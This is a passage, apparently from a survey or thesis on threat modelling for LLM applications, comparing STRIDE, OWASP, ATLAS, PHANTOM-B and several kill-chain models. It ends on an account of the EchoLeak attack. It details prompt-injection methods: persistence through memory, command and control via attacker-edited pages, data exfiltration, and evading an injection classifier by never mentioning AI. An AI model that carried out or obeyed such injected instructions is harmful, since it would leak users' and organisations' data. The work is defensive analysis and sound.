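STRIDE includes tampering as a category but does not list ways to tamper with a language model. To find these, Nagaraja and Bahsi used two catalogues. ATLAS, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, collects the techniques attackers use against AI systems and groups them by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage. The Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks. They started with ATLAS, added conventional attacks and then added excessive agency and insecure output handling, two OWASP risks that had no equivalent in ATLAS.

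They left out overreliance, a third OWASP risk without an equivalent, because they were not studying hallucination and assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. That assumption is awkward in a study of harmful medical advice, because an attacker who plants a false dosage depends on a doctor or patient believing it.

Both catalogues have since changed a good deal. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August 2026. The table lists the edition's ten risks in the order reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with the closest STRIDE type for each. Some pairings come from Nagaraja and Bahsi's results, and the others follow from the definitions.

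| OWASP risk, 2026 | Closest STRIDE type | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Tampering | Hidden text in a knowledge base article |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Information disclosure | An answer that contains another patient's record |
| 3. Excessive agency | Elevation of privilege | An assistant that can edit records but only needs to read them |
| 4. Supply chain | Spoofing or tampering | A fake model version from the repository |
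| 5. Data and model poisoning | Tampering | A model altered to give bad advice about one drug |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Denial of service | Demanding queries that delay doctors' answers |
| 7. Misinformation | None | A dosage that the model invents |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Information disclosure | A user who extracts the developers' instructions |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Tampering or information disclosure | A planted document that the search always retrieves |
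| 10. Improper output handling | Depends on what runs the output | A script that runs in the patient portal |

STRIDE has no category for misinformation because misinformation doesn't require an attacker. OWASP's ten risks don't include repudiation, and they cover spoofing only through the supply chain. A hospital that used only the OWASP list might never check whether its logs can show which prompt led to a piece of treatment advice.

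The experts' votes still largely determine the ranking, so it is not a list of the most frequent attacks. The 2026 edition is the first to check those votes against incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the data covers 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection came first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few cases have been recorded. Misinformation would have ranked far higher by incidents than it did by votes. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that votes and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk that Nagaraja and Bahsi had to add to ATLAS by hand.

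ATLAS has grown quickly. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski and colleagues) used a version with 14 tactics and 58 techniques, only six of them specific to language models. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies of attacks, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which should help teams that can't consider all of them.

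Because of these changes, a code in an old threat model may now refer to a different risk. In the edition Nagaraja and Bahsi used, LLM02 meant insecure output handling, which is now tenth on the list under a slightly different name. A threat model should therefore give the edition with every code. Matching the two catalogues also takes judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi found no ATLAS equivalent for insecure output handling, while Jedrzejewski and colleagues paired it with the extraction of a model's hidden instructions, which is at best a loose fit.

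### STRIDE on other applications

In an earlier paper, *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, Tete (2024) applied STRIDE to LLM-Doctor, a medical assistant that called OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over the internet. Working without a detailed diagram, Tete named one threat for each of the six STRIDE types and rated them with DREAD, an older scoring method. Tete classified prompt injection as tampering and proposed input validation and integrity checks as the remedy.

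Nagaraja and Bahsi object that Tete's threats are not linked to particular components, so a developer can't tell where to make a change. The six threats also don't name three attacks that Tete had earlier described in some detail: data poisoning, SQL injection through the model and unsafe handling of the model's output. One threat per letter was too few. The list may still have been a worthwhile way to introduce a team to the subject.

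*LLM in the Middle* (2025) goes further by giving each STRIDE type a meaning specific to language models and recording the attacker's goal and capabilities for each risk. It also adjusts severity to the scenario. For example, an attack that wastes the application's tokens scores higher when the attacker needs no special privileges.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough test on a live system in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*. They studied custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. They started from the possible attackers rather than the elements of a diagram. A malicious developer may attack users, a malicious user may attack the developer or other users, and the two may cooperate to distribute harmful material. They then identified five channels an attack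 could use: conversation, files, the network, program commands and authentication with other services.

The researchers found 26 attack vectors, with at least two in every STRIDE category, and validated 19 of them fully or partly on the real platform. They chose not to test others that might have affected it. Some of the 26 seem to be repeats, since the paper's summary names only 15 attacks, several of which work for more than one kind of attacker.

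Many of the findings have little to do with the language model itself. The platform showed users only the domain a custom GPT was contacting, so a malicious developer could send them to a harmful page on a trusted site. If a GPT could run code, any user could list the directory that held the developer's uploaded files. Each conversation got a virtual machine with a different identifier, so Tao and colleagues suggested that investigators might struggle to link an action to a person. Testing only for prompt injection would probably have missed all three problems. The last is a repudiation threat, a category missing from OWASP's list.

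The study also shows how much the choice of attackers matters. It treats an application's developer as a potential attacker, whereas Nagaraja and Bahsi trusted the hospital's own developers. Tao and colleagues have no separate category for an outsider who plants text on a website and never uses the GPT. The nearest case is a malicious user who studies a GPT's behaviour and then builds websites for it to find. The validated attacks show that STRIDE can find real problems in such a platform. They don't show how many it missed, because nobody applied a second method for comparison.

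Jedrzejewski and colleagues want a language model to do part of this work, because going through 167 pairings by hand is slow. Their planned tool would retrieve design documents and earlier threat models, draft a new one and update it whenever the architecture changed. It would also check each draft and give it a quality score. In an early test, they described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model, without giving examples. The response included options to analyse the whole system or one component, using either OWASP's list or ATLAS, but it didn't make clear which threat modelling method would be applied. The researchers found the result encouraging, though they reported no measure of accuracy and the model was already old.

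An automated draft of a threat model is useful only if someone can see what is missing from it. Shostack recalls a student who judged a diagram made by a language model to be "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries. A tool that produces such drafts would itself be an LLM-integrated application, so the documents it retrieves could contain instructions to omit a threat.

### Trust inside a boundary

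The trust boundaries save work only if the analyst can safely ignore what happens within them. Nagaraja and Bahsi put the model in a boundary by itself, so the analyst treats everything it reads and writes as suspect. This is sensible, and a defender of STRIDE could cite it as evidence that the method can handle prompt injection.

The diagram shows the prompt as a single flow, although its text comes from several sources. If the analyst marks this flow as untrusted, the label also covers the developers' instructions and does not show which part of the prompt needs attention.

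The model's response also poses a risk when it returns to the task planner, which sends instructions to the task executor. Both components sit inside the orchestrator's boundary, so the flow between them counts as secure. If an injected article causes the model to request another patient's record, the request travels along this unexamined flow to the task executor, which can fetch the record.

An analyst can fix this without new notation. Shostack also says that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models or for MCP servers, which connect models to tools. The diagram could show a separate flow into the prompt for each source, labelled with who might have written the text. The analyst could then treat the model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the prompt, and follow that output through the orchestrator until something checks it. But the analyst has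 to know to take these steps, because none of the six STRIDE categories suggests them.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, takes a simpler approach and treats the model as a possible attacker. A model can be an asset, since attackers may want its weights or computing power, and a control, if developers rely on it to refuse bad requests. nccdavid adds the role of threat actor, on the grounds that anyone who can put text in front of a model can influence what it does.

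In nccdavid's example, users reach a company's data through an interface that limits what each can see. The model has its own connection to the data, and may need to read several customers' financial records to compare them. A user who controls the model's input can then bypass the interface's limits. nccdavid concludes that a model should have no access that the developers would deny to an attacker, and that its permissions should follow those of the user it is serving. The application should also check the model's output as it would any untrusted input.

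In the hospital system, this rule immediately flags the flow from the planner to the executor, because the planner's requests are now suspect. Applied literally, though, the rule would stop the assistant from reading any patient records, which it needs to do its job. Tying the assistant's access to the current user is more workable. An injection in an article read during one patient's session could then not reach anybody else's record, but it could still expose or misuse that patient's own.

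nccdavid can call the model a "threat actor" without assuming it has intentions, so the term need not conflict with Shostack's separate warning against attributing human traits to models. The label is a worst-case assumption about the model's output, much like the one a firewall administrator makes about internet traffic. nccdavid also thinks existing threat modelling needs little change to accommodate this approach. That seems right for this problem, because the fix amounts to moving one trust boundary.

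### Tools that the model chooses at run time

A data flow diagram shows the connections that exist when the team draws it. This causes little trouble in the hospital, where the model can choose among only a few external resources and the diagram already shows a flow to each. The order of the calls may vary between questions, but the diagram doesn't specify order.

Changes to the connections themselves cause more trouble. A user may add a plugin, or an agent may read the description of a new tool halfway through a task. Tao and colleagues note that developers can update custom GPTs after publication, so inspecting them before release is not enough and the platform has to keep monitoring them.

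A defender of STRIDE can answer that the team should draw a flow for everything the application's credentials permit, whether or not the developers expect the model to use it. nccdavid similarly advises developers to protect internal interfaces as if they were public once a model can call them. If code outside the model enforces a fixed list of permitted tools, the diagram stays accurate whatever the model does. The answer is much weaker for a general-purpose agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access. Its diagram would be correct but nearly useless, since almost anything could connect to almost anything else.

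Two extensions deal specifically with agents. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the ecosystem of agents, and includes threats that cross between layers. This helps identify interactions that a component-by-component analysis can miss. Shostack did not evaluate most aspects of MAESTRO but rated the effort of learning it as very high, because it does not build on the four questions that many teams already use.

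ASTRIDE keeps the six original types and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. The extra letter is an easy way to make sure that somebody raises these threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi's most practical result came from finding the same threat at two different elements. To keep that benefit, a team using ASTRIDE has to apply the A to each element in turn rather than record prompt injection only once.

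### PHANTOM-B and failures without an attacker

Shostack proposes a second checklist, PHANTOM-B, to cover the gaps in STRIDE. The team applies STRIDE to the whole system and PHANTOM-B only to the parts that contain or call a language model. The eight letters of PHANTOM-B stand for the following threats.

| Threat | What the team considers | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How somebody could get instructions into the input | Instructions hidden in a knowledge base article |
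| Hallucination | What happens when an output is false | A reference to a drug trial that never took place |
| Anthropomorphization | Whether people expect the model to behave like a person | Developers who rely on telling the model not to reveal records |
| Non-explainability | Who will need a reason for an output | A doctor who must justify a change of treatment |
| Training issues | Whether the training data was poor or poisoned | A model that gives bad advice when a certain phrase appears |
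| Over-reliance | What the model decides or controls without oversight | Treatment advice that no clinician reviews |
| Missing security engineering | Whether the team did the ordinary security work | A patient portal that runs scripts from the model's answers |
| Biases | Whether the model's biases are acceptable for this use | Worse advice for one group of patients |

In the training entry, Shostack cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. The hospital can't inspect a supplier's training data, so Shostack suggests taking the risk into account when choosing a model.

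PHANTOM-B includes misinformation and overreliance, which have no category in STRIDE and which Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded. It also extends repudiation to cover the difficulty of establishing why a model produced an output. Even perfect logs may show only the prompt and the output, and the model's own explanation may be plausible but invented. Running the same prompt again may not help either, because the output can differ.

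However, the checklist stretches the meaning of "threat". Hallucination, bias and unexplained answers can all do harm with no attacker present, so a team that wants to know about deliberate attacks will have to separate these from the attacks afterwards. Still, several of these failures determine how much an attack achieves. A pharmacist who checks every dose would catch the false dosage in a planted article, but the error may be fatal if the hospital has grown used to accepting the assistant's advice. A STRIDE table would not record this over-reliance.

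Shostack intends PHANTOM-B's eight words as prompts for discussion, not as categories for sorting threats. That avoids some of the strained classifications in the hospital study, such as listing staff theft under repudiation. PHANTOM-B covers only those who call a model, not those who train one, and it offers no defences. Shostack's comparison with other tools rates it as easy to learn and use but low in detail, and rates ATLAS as the opposite. Shostack is rating his own new tool, and no independent trial supports the ratings. They are at least plausible, since eight words are quicker to learn than a hundred techniques.

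### A list without an order

None of this puts the threats in sequence. Recording preconditions helps a little, because a STRIDE table can then note that an injection requires a stolen account, but the reader still has to find the row that explains how an attacker steals one.

PHANTOM-B does no better here. Shostack prefers a short mnemonic to the main alternative, the "kill chain", partly because its language is more neutral and has less jargon. That is a reasonable concern if doctors and managers are to take part in the discussion, as a military metaphor may put them off or make the attack sound more organised than it is. But this is an objection to vocabulary, and a team could rename the stages of a kill chain and still learn which step has to come first.

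The best defence of STRIDE is that its inventors designed it to find threats, which a team has to do before it can arrange them. Nagaraja and Bahsi took this view in their later work, where they used the hospital's threats, and the boundary at which each one occurs, as the starting point for attack trees.

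## Kill-chain models for attacks on LLM applications

A kill chain lists the steps of an attack in order, which a STRIDE table does not. The phrase comes from the US military, whose doctrine for striking a target has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They had in mind well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organisations.

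### The original chain

Lockheed Martin's chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses a target and researches it, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker combines an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in some program, with software for remote access. They often hide both in an ordinary file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
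4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, either because of the flaw or because somebody opened the file.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor so that the attacker can return.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that belongs to the attacker, who can now send it commands.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do. Usually they steal data, but they may only want to use the machine to reach others.

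Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker must get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." This contradicted the common belief that a determined attacker always has the advantage. For example, if a group exploits a flaw that nobody else knows about but sends the exploit from a server it has used before, defenders can block the server without learning of the flaw. The order of the stages also helps investigators. If a machine is already contacting an attacker's server, delivery, exploitation and installation must have succeeded, and the investigators should work out how.

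However, blocking one stage stops only that attempt, and the attacker can try again. In the paper's example, the same group tries three times in seven months and changes its file and its delivery method after the first failure. Blocking a stage also works only if the attack depends on it. A thief who copies a file as soon as the victim opens an attachment has no use for a backdoor, so a defence against backdoors won't help. This mattered less to Lockheed Martin, whose attackers wanted to stay for years, but someone attacking an LLM-integrated application may need only a single answer from the model.

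### Tactics without a fixed order

MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of how intruders behave on ordinary networks. MITRE began it in 2013 and compiles it mainly from public reports of real intrusions. The October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, including some new techniques that involve AI. As in ATLAS, each tactic is an aim, such as getting hold of passwords. Unlike the stages of a kill chain, the tactics are "unordered", according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, because an intruder's aims change during an operation and some tactics may never come up. MITRE considers ATT&CK and the kill chain complementary, with ATT&CK the more detailed.

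Fourteen of the 16 tactics in the July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, ATLAS lists the misuse of an agent's tools under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

An analyst can use such a catalogue to label each step of a past attack, but it is less useful to a hospital trying to work out what an attacker would have to do first.

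### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues returned to an ordered chain and rewrote its stages for language models. They call the attacks promptware, meaning prompts "engineered to behave like malware" by exploiting an application's model and misusing its context and permissions. The prompt may be text, an image or a sound recording. An attack that exploits a memory bug in the application's code isn't promptware, even if it does the same damage, because it doesn't work through the model.

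| Stage | What happens | What it depends on | Can the attacker skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window | A source that the application reads | No |
| 2. Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past a refusal | Instructions already in the context window | Yes, if the model would do the task anyway |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The model works out what the application can reach | A model that can reason about its context | Yes, if the attacker already knows the application |
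| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive in a memory or a stored document | Storage that the application will read again | Yes, unless a later stage needs it |
| 5. Command and control | The application fetches new instructions from the attacker | Persistence, and access to content on the internet | Yes |
| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Shared data, messages or broad permissions | Yes |
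| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | The application's tools and permissions | No |

Initial access starts when the attacker prepares a source, for instance by sending a calendar invitation, and ends when the injected text reaches the context window. It includes any disguise that gets the text past a filter. Some versions of the kill chain make evasion a separate stage, but Brodt and colleagues treat it as part of the other stages, since an attacker may have to hide at any point. One evasion method works against applications that fix their plan before they read any outside content. The injected text contains an instruction that takes effect only when the user next says something ordinary, by which time the application is making a new plan.

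Unlike the promptware chain, MITRE ATLAS separates the arrival of a malicious prompt from the moment the model acts on it. According to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an injection "can be an initial access vector", but ATLAS lists the technique under execution. It lists a separate technique, getting a prompt in through a public-facing application, under initial access. A malicious article might sit in the hospital's knowledge base for months before a question retrieves it, and the hospital could find and delete it at any point in between. In the promptware chain, all those months fall within the first stage.

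### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

In Lockheed Martin's chain, attackers do their research from outside, before they send anything. Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance third because the compromised model does it from inside. An attacker who poisons a web page may not know which applications will read it, but the injected text can have the model search its context for files, other agents and places to store data, and choose the next step based on what it finds. In an essay for general readers, Brodt and colleagues say this depends entirely on the model's ability to reason about its context. A more capable model would presumably do this better.

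An attacker who targets one known product can write every step into the prompt beforehand. Brodt and colleagues count this as skipping reconnaissance, which is a little misleading, because somebody still had to find out how the product behaves, even if that research happened outside the chain. ATLAS is clearer because it separates reconnaissance, which helps plan an operation, from discovery, which means looking around after entry. The hospital can hinder reconnaissance by not publishing which knowledge base the assistant consults, and it can hinder discovery by keeping the assistant from seeing tools that the current user doesn't need.

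### Two kinds of persistence

Without persistence, the attacker has to inject the instructions again for every interaction. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways to avoid this.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's instructions sit in an email, a document or a calendar entry. They do nothing until the application retrieves that item, normally in response to a question on a related topic. In retrieval-independent persistence, the instructions enter the application's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" or Gemini's "saved information". The application then adds them to every later conversation, whatever the topic.

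Brodt and colleagues call the second kind stronger because it guarantees that the instructions will return to the context window, though the model may still ignore them. The first kind can come close to that guarantee if the attacker chooses the topic well. In the hospital, an article about a common painkiller would come up far more often than one about a rare disease.

The two kinds also differ in how many people they affect. A memory usually belongs to one user, while a document in a shared knowledge base can reach everyone who asks about its subject. An attacker targeting a particular doctor would probably prefer the memory, and one trying to harm as many patients as possible would probably prefer the knowledge base.

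An attack that disappears after one interaction can still do irreversible harm, for example by making the assistant send a patient's record to a stranger. The essay underrates such an attack by calling it "a nuisance".

### Control, spread and the final objective

An attacker with a persistent foothold can set up command and control. The stored instructions make the application keep checking a web page that the attacker can edit, so the attacker can change the application's behaviour without another injection. In an ordinary intrusion, the backdoor connects to the attacker's server. Here the application fetches the attacker's commands through its normal browsing, which may make the traffic harder to spot.

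Brodt and colleagues say that command and control is impossible without persistence, which they define as surviving across sessions. Their dataset contains an exception, an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which the injected instructions lasted only for the session but still made Copilot fetch new commands. More accurately, the foothold has to last until the next command arrives.

Promptware spreads through the connections that make an assistant useful, whereas lateral movement in an ordinary network relies on software flaws, stolen passwords or trust between machines. One agent's output may hijack another agent in the same application, or an assistant with wide permissions on a phone may open other apps. The attack can also spread beyond the device if a compromised email assistant copies the injected text into messages it drafts, which the recipients' assistants then read. In the hospital,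 an assistant that could write to patient records might save the text in one, where another doctor's session would pick it up.

The damage at the last stage depends on what the application is allowed to do. For data theft, Brodt and colleagues cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an application reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an application with all three properties using only the first and last stages, without a jailbreak or persistence.

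### NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* presents a chain of five stages with an optional loop. The framework's guiding principle is to assume that prompt injection will happen. The table compares NVIDIA's chain with the promptware chain.

| NVIDIA's stage | What the attacker does | Closest promptware stage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
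| Recon | Studies documentation, probes the application and provokes errors | Reconnaissance | Comes before entry |
| Poison | Places malicious input where the model will process it | Initial access | Also covers poisoned training data and altered images |
| Hijack | Gets the model's output to serve the attack | Privilege escalation, in part | Doesn't require a refusal to overcome |
| Persist | Keeps the input in the session history, a memory, a shared database or an agent's plan | Persistence | Includes survival within a single session |
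| Iterate/pivot (optional loop) | Rewrites an agent's goals, poisons more sources or has the agent fetch new orders | Command and control; lateral movement | Treats both as repetitions of the earlier stages |
| Impact | Uses the hijacked output to trigger real actions, such as payments | Actions on objective | Very little |

NVIDIA's worked example is an application that answers questions from a store of documents. The attacker learns from documentation and test prompts that the store holds valuable internal material and also takes in comments from a public developer forum. They post a comment containing hidden instructions. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the comment along with internal documents, and the hijacked model encodes the documents in its answer. The user's browser then sends the data to the attacker's server in a request. The attack persists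 without further effort because the comment stays in the store until someone removes it. The optional loop does not apply, since the application follows a fixed procedure and can't change its own plan.

The example shows why separating hijack from impact is useful. The model only produced text, and the browser sent the data. Restricting which servers the browser could contact would have prevented the theft even with the model fully under the attacker's influence. The promptware chain includes both events in its last stage, so it doesn't highlight the gap between them.

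NVIDIA's recon stage also includes a form of prompt injection, because the attacker tests injections in their own session, where the damage is usually limited, before planting one for other people. The hospital could therefore treat strange prompts from an ordinary patient account as a possible warning of an attack on someone else.

### Does a jailbreak escalate privileges?

Privilege escalation, which STRIDE calls elevation of privilege, normally means something like going from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues concede that a model has no such accounts, and they redefine privilege as the model's willingness to use an ability that it was trained or instructed by its developers to withhold. In their essay, they compare a jailbreak to gaining administrator rights.

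The comparison is weak because a jailbreak doesn't change anybody's permissions. Suppose the hospital's assistant uses a database account that can read only the current patient's record. A jailbreak may lead the model to request another patient's record, but the database will still reject the request.

It fits better where developers have relied on the model's refusal instead of restricting the account's permissions. If the account can read every record and only a written instruction stops the assistant from doing so, an attacker who overcomes the refusal can get every record. The result is the same as an escalation, though most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the account.

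MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* classifies a jailbreak by its purpose. It counts as defence evasion if the attacker wants forbidden information or content, and as privilege escalation if they want to use the model's tools. This is an improvement, but an attacker can also use those tools through a routine request, without any jailbreak. They have still borrowed somebody else's permissions, as with any confused deputy. It therefore seems more accurate to place the escalation at the point where the application runs a tool on the attacker's behalf, whether or not the attacker had to bypass a refusal. ATLAS allows for this by listing tool misuse itself under privilege escalation.

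Brodt and colleagues go too far in calling a successful jailbreak "the key to enabling the next steps", because they accept that routine requests don't need one.

Researchers also disagree about what a jailbreak is. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, reserve the word for attacks on the model's own safety training. If injected text makes a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor, they call it a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. Brodt and colleagues also count breaking a developer's instruction as privilege escalation. The same attack therefore has one more stage under their definition, which affects any attempt to judge how advanced attacks have become by counting stages.

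### Is "malware" the right word?

The word "malware" suits some attacks well. An email that makes each assistant copy it into further emails behaves like a computer worm, and instructions that stay in an assistant's memory and make it leak every conversation behave like spyware. Brodt and colleagues also favour the word for a practical reason. They think the term "prompt injection" encourages teams to look for a sufficiently accurate filter, whereas people who hear "malware" already expect to need several layers of defence.

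A common objection to kill-chain models of these attacks is that malware runs as coded, while a model may or may not follow a prompt. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two prompt injection competitions achieved their goal. That figure includes early attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often a finished attack succeeds, but it suggests that developing a working injection takes many tries.

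Unreliability alone probably doesn't disqualify the word. Conventional attacks fail too, and the Rowhammer chain in *Cascade* had an estimated success rate well below 100%. A low rate may also be enough for an attacker whose web page reaches thousands of assistants.

A more serious problem is that injected text has no fixed form. Lockheed Martin's defenders relied on intruders reusing things that take time and money to replace, such as a server address or a file that a scanner could recognise. Rewording a prompt takes almost no time or money. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this by calling promptware "polymorphic", a term for malware that keeps changing its appearance. A hospital that bought an "anti-promptware" product could not rely on it to recognise attacks the way a virus scanner does. Some things are still hard for attackers to replace, however. An attacker who wants data sent out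 needs an address to receive it, which defenders can recognise.

The injected text also can't do anything by itself. It needs a model to interpret it and an orchestrator to carry out the result, just as a malicious macro in a Word document needs a host program. This reliance on other software affects clean-up, because reinstalling that software won't remove an instruction stored in a mailbox.

The word sounds disproportionate for mild cases. A job applicant who hides a flattering instruction in a CV has cheated, but few people would say they had written malware. The word also doesn't fit an article that gives a false dosage but contains no instructions, although that could kill someone. In their essay, Brodt and colleagues compare the chain to Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and NotPetya, which disrupted companies around the world. The comparison may be fair in structure,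 since all of them proceed in stages, but it also suggests similar damage, which the published cases don't yet support.

### Where the chain begins and ends

If the application can run code, the attacker may take over the machine it runs on. Brodt and colleagues consider this the most severe outcome and note that it can start a new kill chain, unrelated to the first. The attacker can then install a conventional backdoor and control it from an ordinary server. Because the attack no longer depends on the model, switching off the assistant would not help.

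Brodt and colleagues count command and control as a promptware stage only if it runs through prompts, which is consistent with their definition. As a result, an attack that gives somebody complete control of a server may have fewer stages than one that quietly alters a chatbot's memory. Exploiting the Flowise flaw, in which a server ran scripts that its model had written, involved little more than an injection and its result. The number of stages therefore reflects how much of an attack worked through prompts and is a poor guide to its severity.

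A conventional attack can also precede the promptware chain. Suppose an intruder breaks into the company that runs the hospital's translator and adds text to the translator's replies. The intruder completes most of Lockheed Martin's chain before the promptware chain starts, and the objective of the first attack is the initial access of the second. If the assistant could also run code, a third chain might follow. A threat model that contains only the promptware chain would miss the initial break-in and the later backdoor, which ordinary security teams know best how to detect.

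Such cases are easier to describe with ATT&CK and ATLAS, because an analyst can keep labelling steps until the attack ends. A team that wants the benefit of an ordered chain can draw each chain separately and note where the result of one meets a precondition of the next.

### What optional stages do to the promise

Brodt and colleagues anticipate many of these complaints. They don't claim that the seven stages cover every attack or always have sharp boundaries, and they accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once. They offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a reasonable answer to arguments about labels, because it matters little whether a jailbreak is called "privilege escalation" as long as the question leads the hospital to check what its assistant could do if it didn't refuse.

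The same answer weakens the best-known argument for kill chains, because blocking a stage stops only the attacks that need it. If the hospital prevented its assistant from storing memories, it would defeat instructions hidden in memory, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who wanted one record from a single session. Every promptware attack needs initial access and an action on the objective, and the essay advises defenders to assume that initial access will succeed. The action on the objective is therefore the only stage that defenders can both expect in every attack and hope to control.

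The middle stages are still worth defending because they determine how long an attack lasts and how far it spreads. But blocking one of them doesn't necessarily break the chain, whereas in Lockheed Martin's model it would.

### Stages of an attack and techniques of injection

Lists of prompt attacks often confuse the stage of an attack, which is how far it has got, with how the attacker worded the text. *InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) proposed a matrix of six tactics and 19 techniques in the style of ATT&CK. One tactic, "identity deception", is a way of persuading a model, while another, "multi-agent exploitation", describes where an attack takes place. An attacker could easily use identity deception to achieve multi-agent exploitation.

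PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies how the attacker constructs the text. It leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how they found wording that works. To derive the six classes, Damianakis and Psounis imagined an attacker with a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else in the text that attacker could change to make the model comply.

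| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presenting the request as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting the text like a message from the system |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Translating or encoding the request |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be a manager |
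| Scenario framing | The situation | Placing the request inside a story |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding the model to refuse |

Attackers can use the same construction at any stage. A false claim of authority might get a model to reveal its tools, save an instruction to memory or forward a message. Damianakis and Psounis therefore treat memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar constructions. They compared PIAtlas, which has six classes of construction, with 44 earlier schemes, including the promptware kill chain, which they list as organised by stage. Nearly half of the 1,488 categories in those schemes did not concern construction, and none of the rest required a seventh class. They still regard the six classes as a working approximation that a new kind of attack could change.

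The distinction matters most for testing. If a hospital tries to plant an instruction in its assistant's memory and fails, it learns little about the assistant's resistance to persistence if every attempt used the same kind of wording. Damianakis and Psounis found this problem in four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents, each of which covered only two to four of the six classes. In a sample from a competition to attack an email assistant with live defences, 69% of the attack texts used obfuscation, compared with 5% in the benchmarks. The competition covered only one type of application, and a language model assigned the labels, although they closely matched a human's on a sample of 300.

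Real attacks have not needed such variety so far. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found none that combined more than three classes. In many of them the clever part was the delivery, for example hiding text in a comment that no human reviewer would see. PIAtlas excludes delivery by design.

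## Documented attacks followed stage by stage

The Nx compromise of August 2025 is the only attack in this section with known victims. Criminals carried it out, whereas security researchers devised the others to show what was possible. The researchers could watch every step of their own attacks, so their accounts are detailed. Those accounts are weaker evidence of how criminals behave, because a researcher may look for an ingenious route when a criminal would use any profitable one.

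### EchoLeak: an email that leaks company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's data, including mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the people who do, and Copilot may later retrieve such an email along with confidential documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found a way to use this to leak data. The vulnerability is officially identified as CVE-2025-32711, and Ravia (2025) describes the attack for the team in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

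The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages closest to the user's question. A short email on one subject would come up only when somebody asked about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on several common workplace topics, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in every section. They expected the system to split the email into pieces, at least one of which would match almost any routine question.

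The researchers had also considered misspelling copies of the text at random, so that the retrieval system would treat the copies as unrelated but the model could still read them. In a test on one of OpenAI's retrieval models, a text and its misspelt copy could be rated less similar than two phrases on different subjects. But the researchers didn't know which retrieval model Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the misspellings to it, and the plain topic headings worked well enough.

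Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injection in incoming text. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia attributes this weakness partly to a shortage of training data, because an injection can be about any subject and in any tone.

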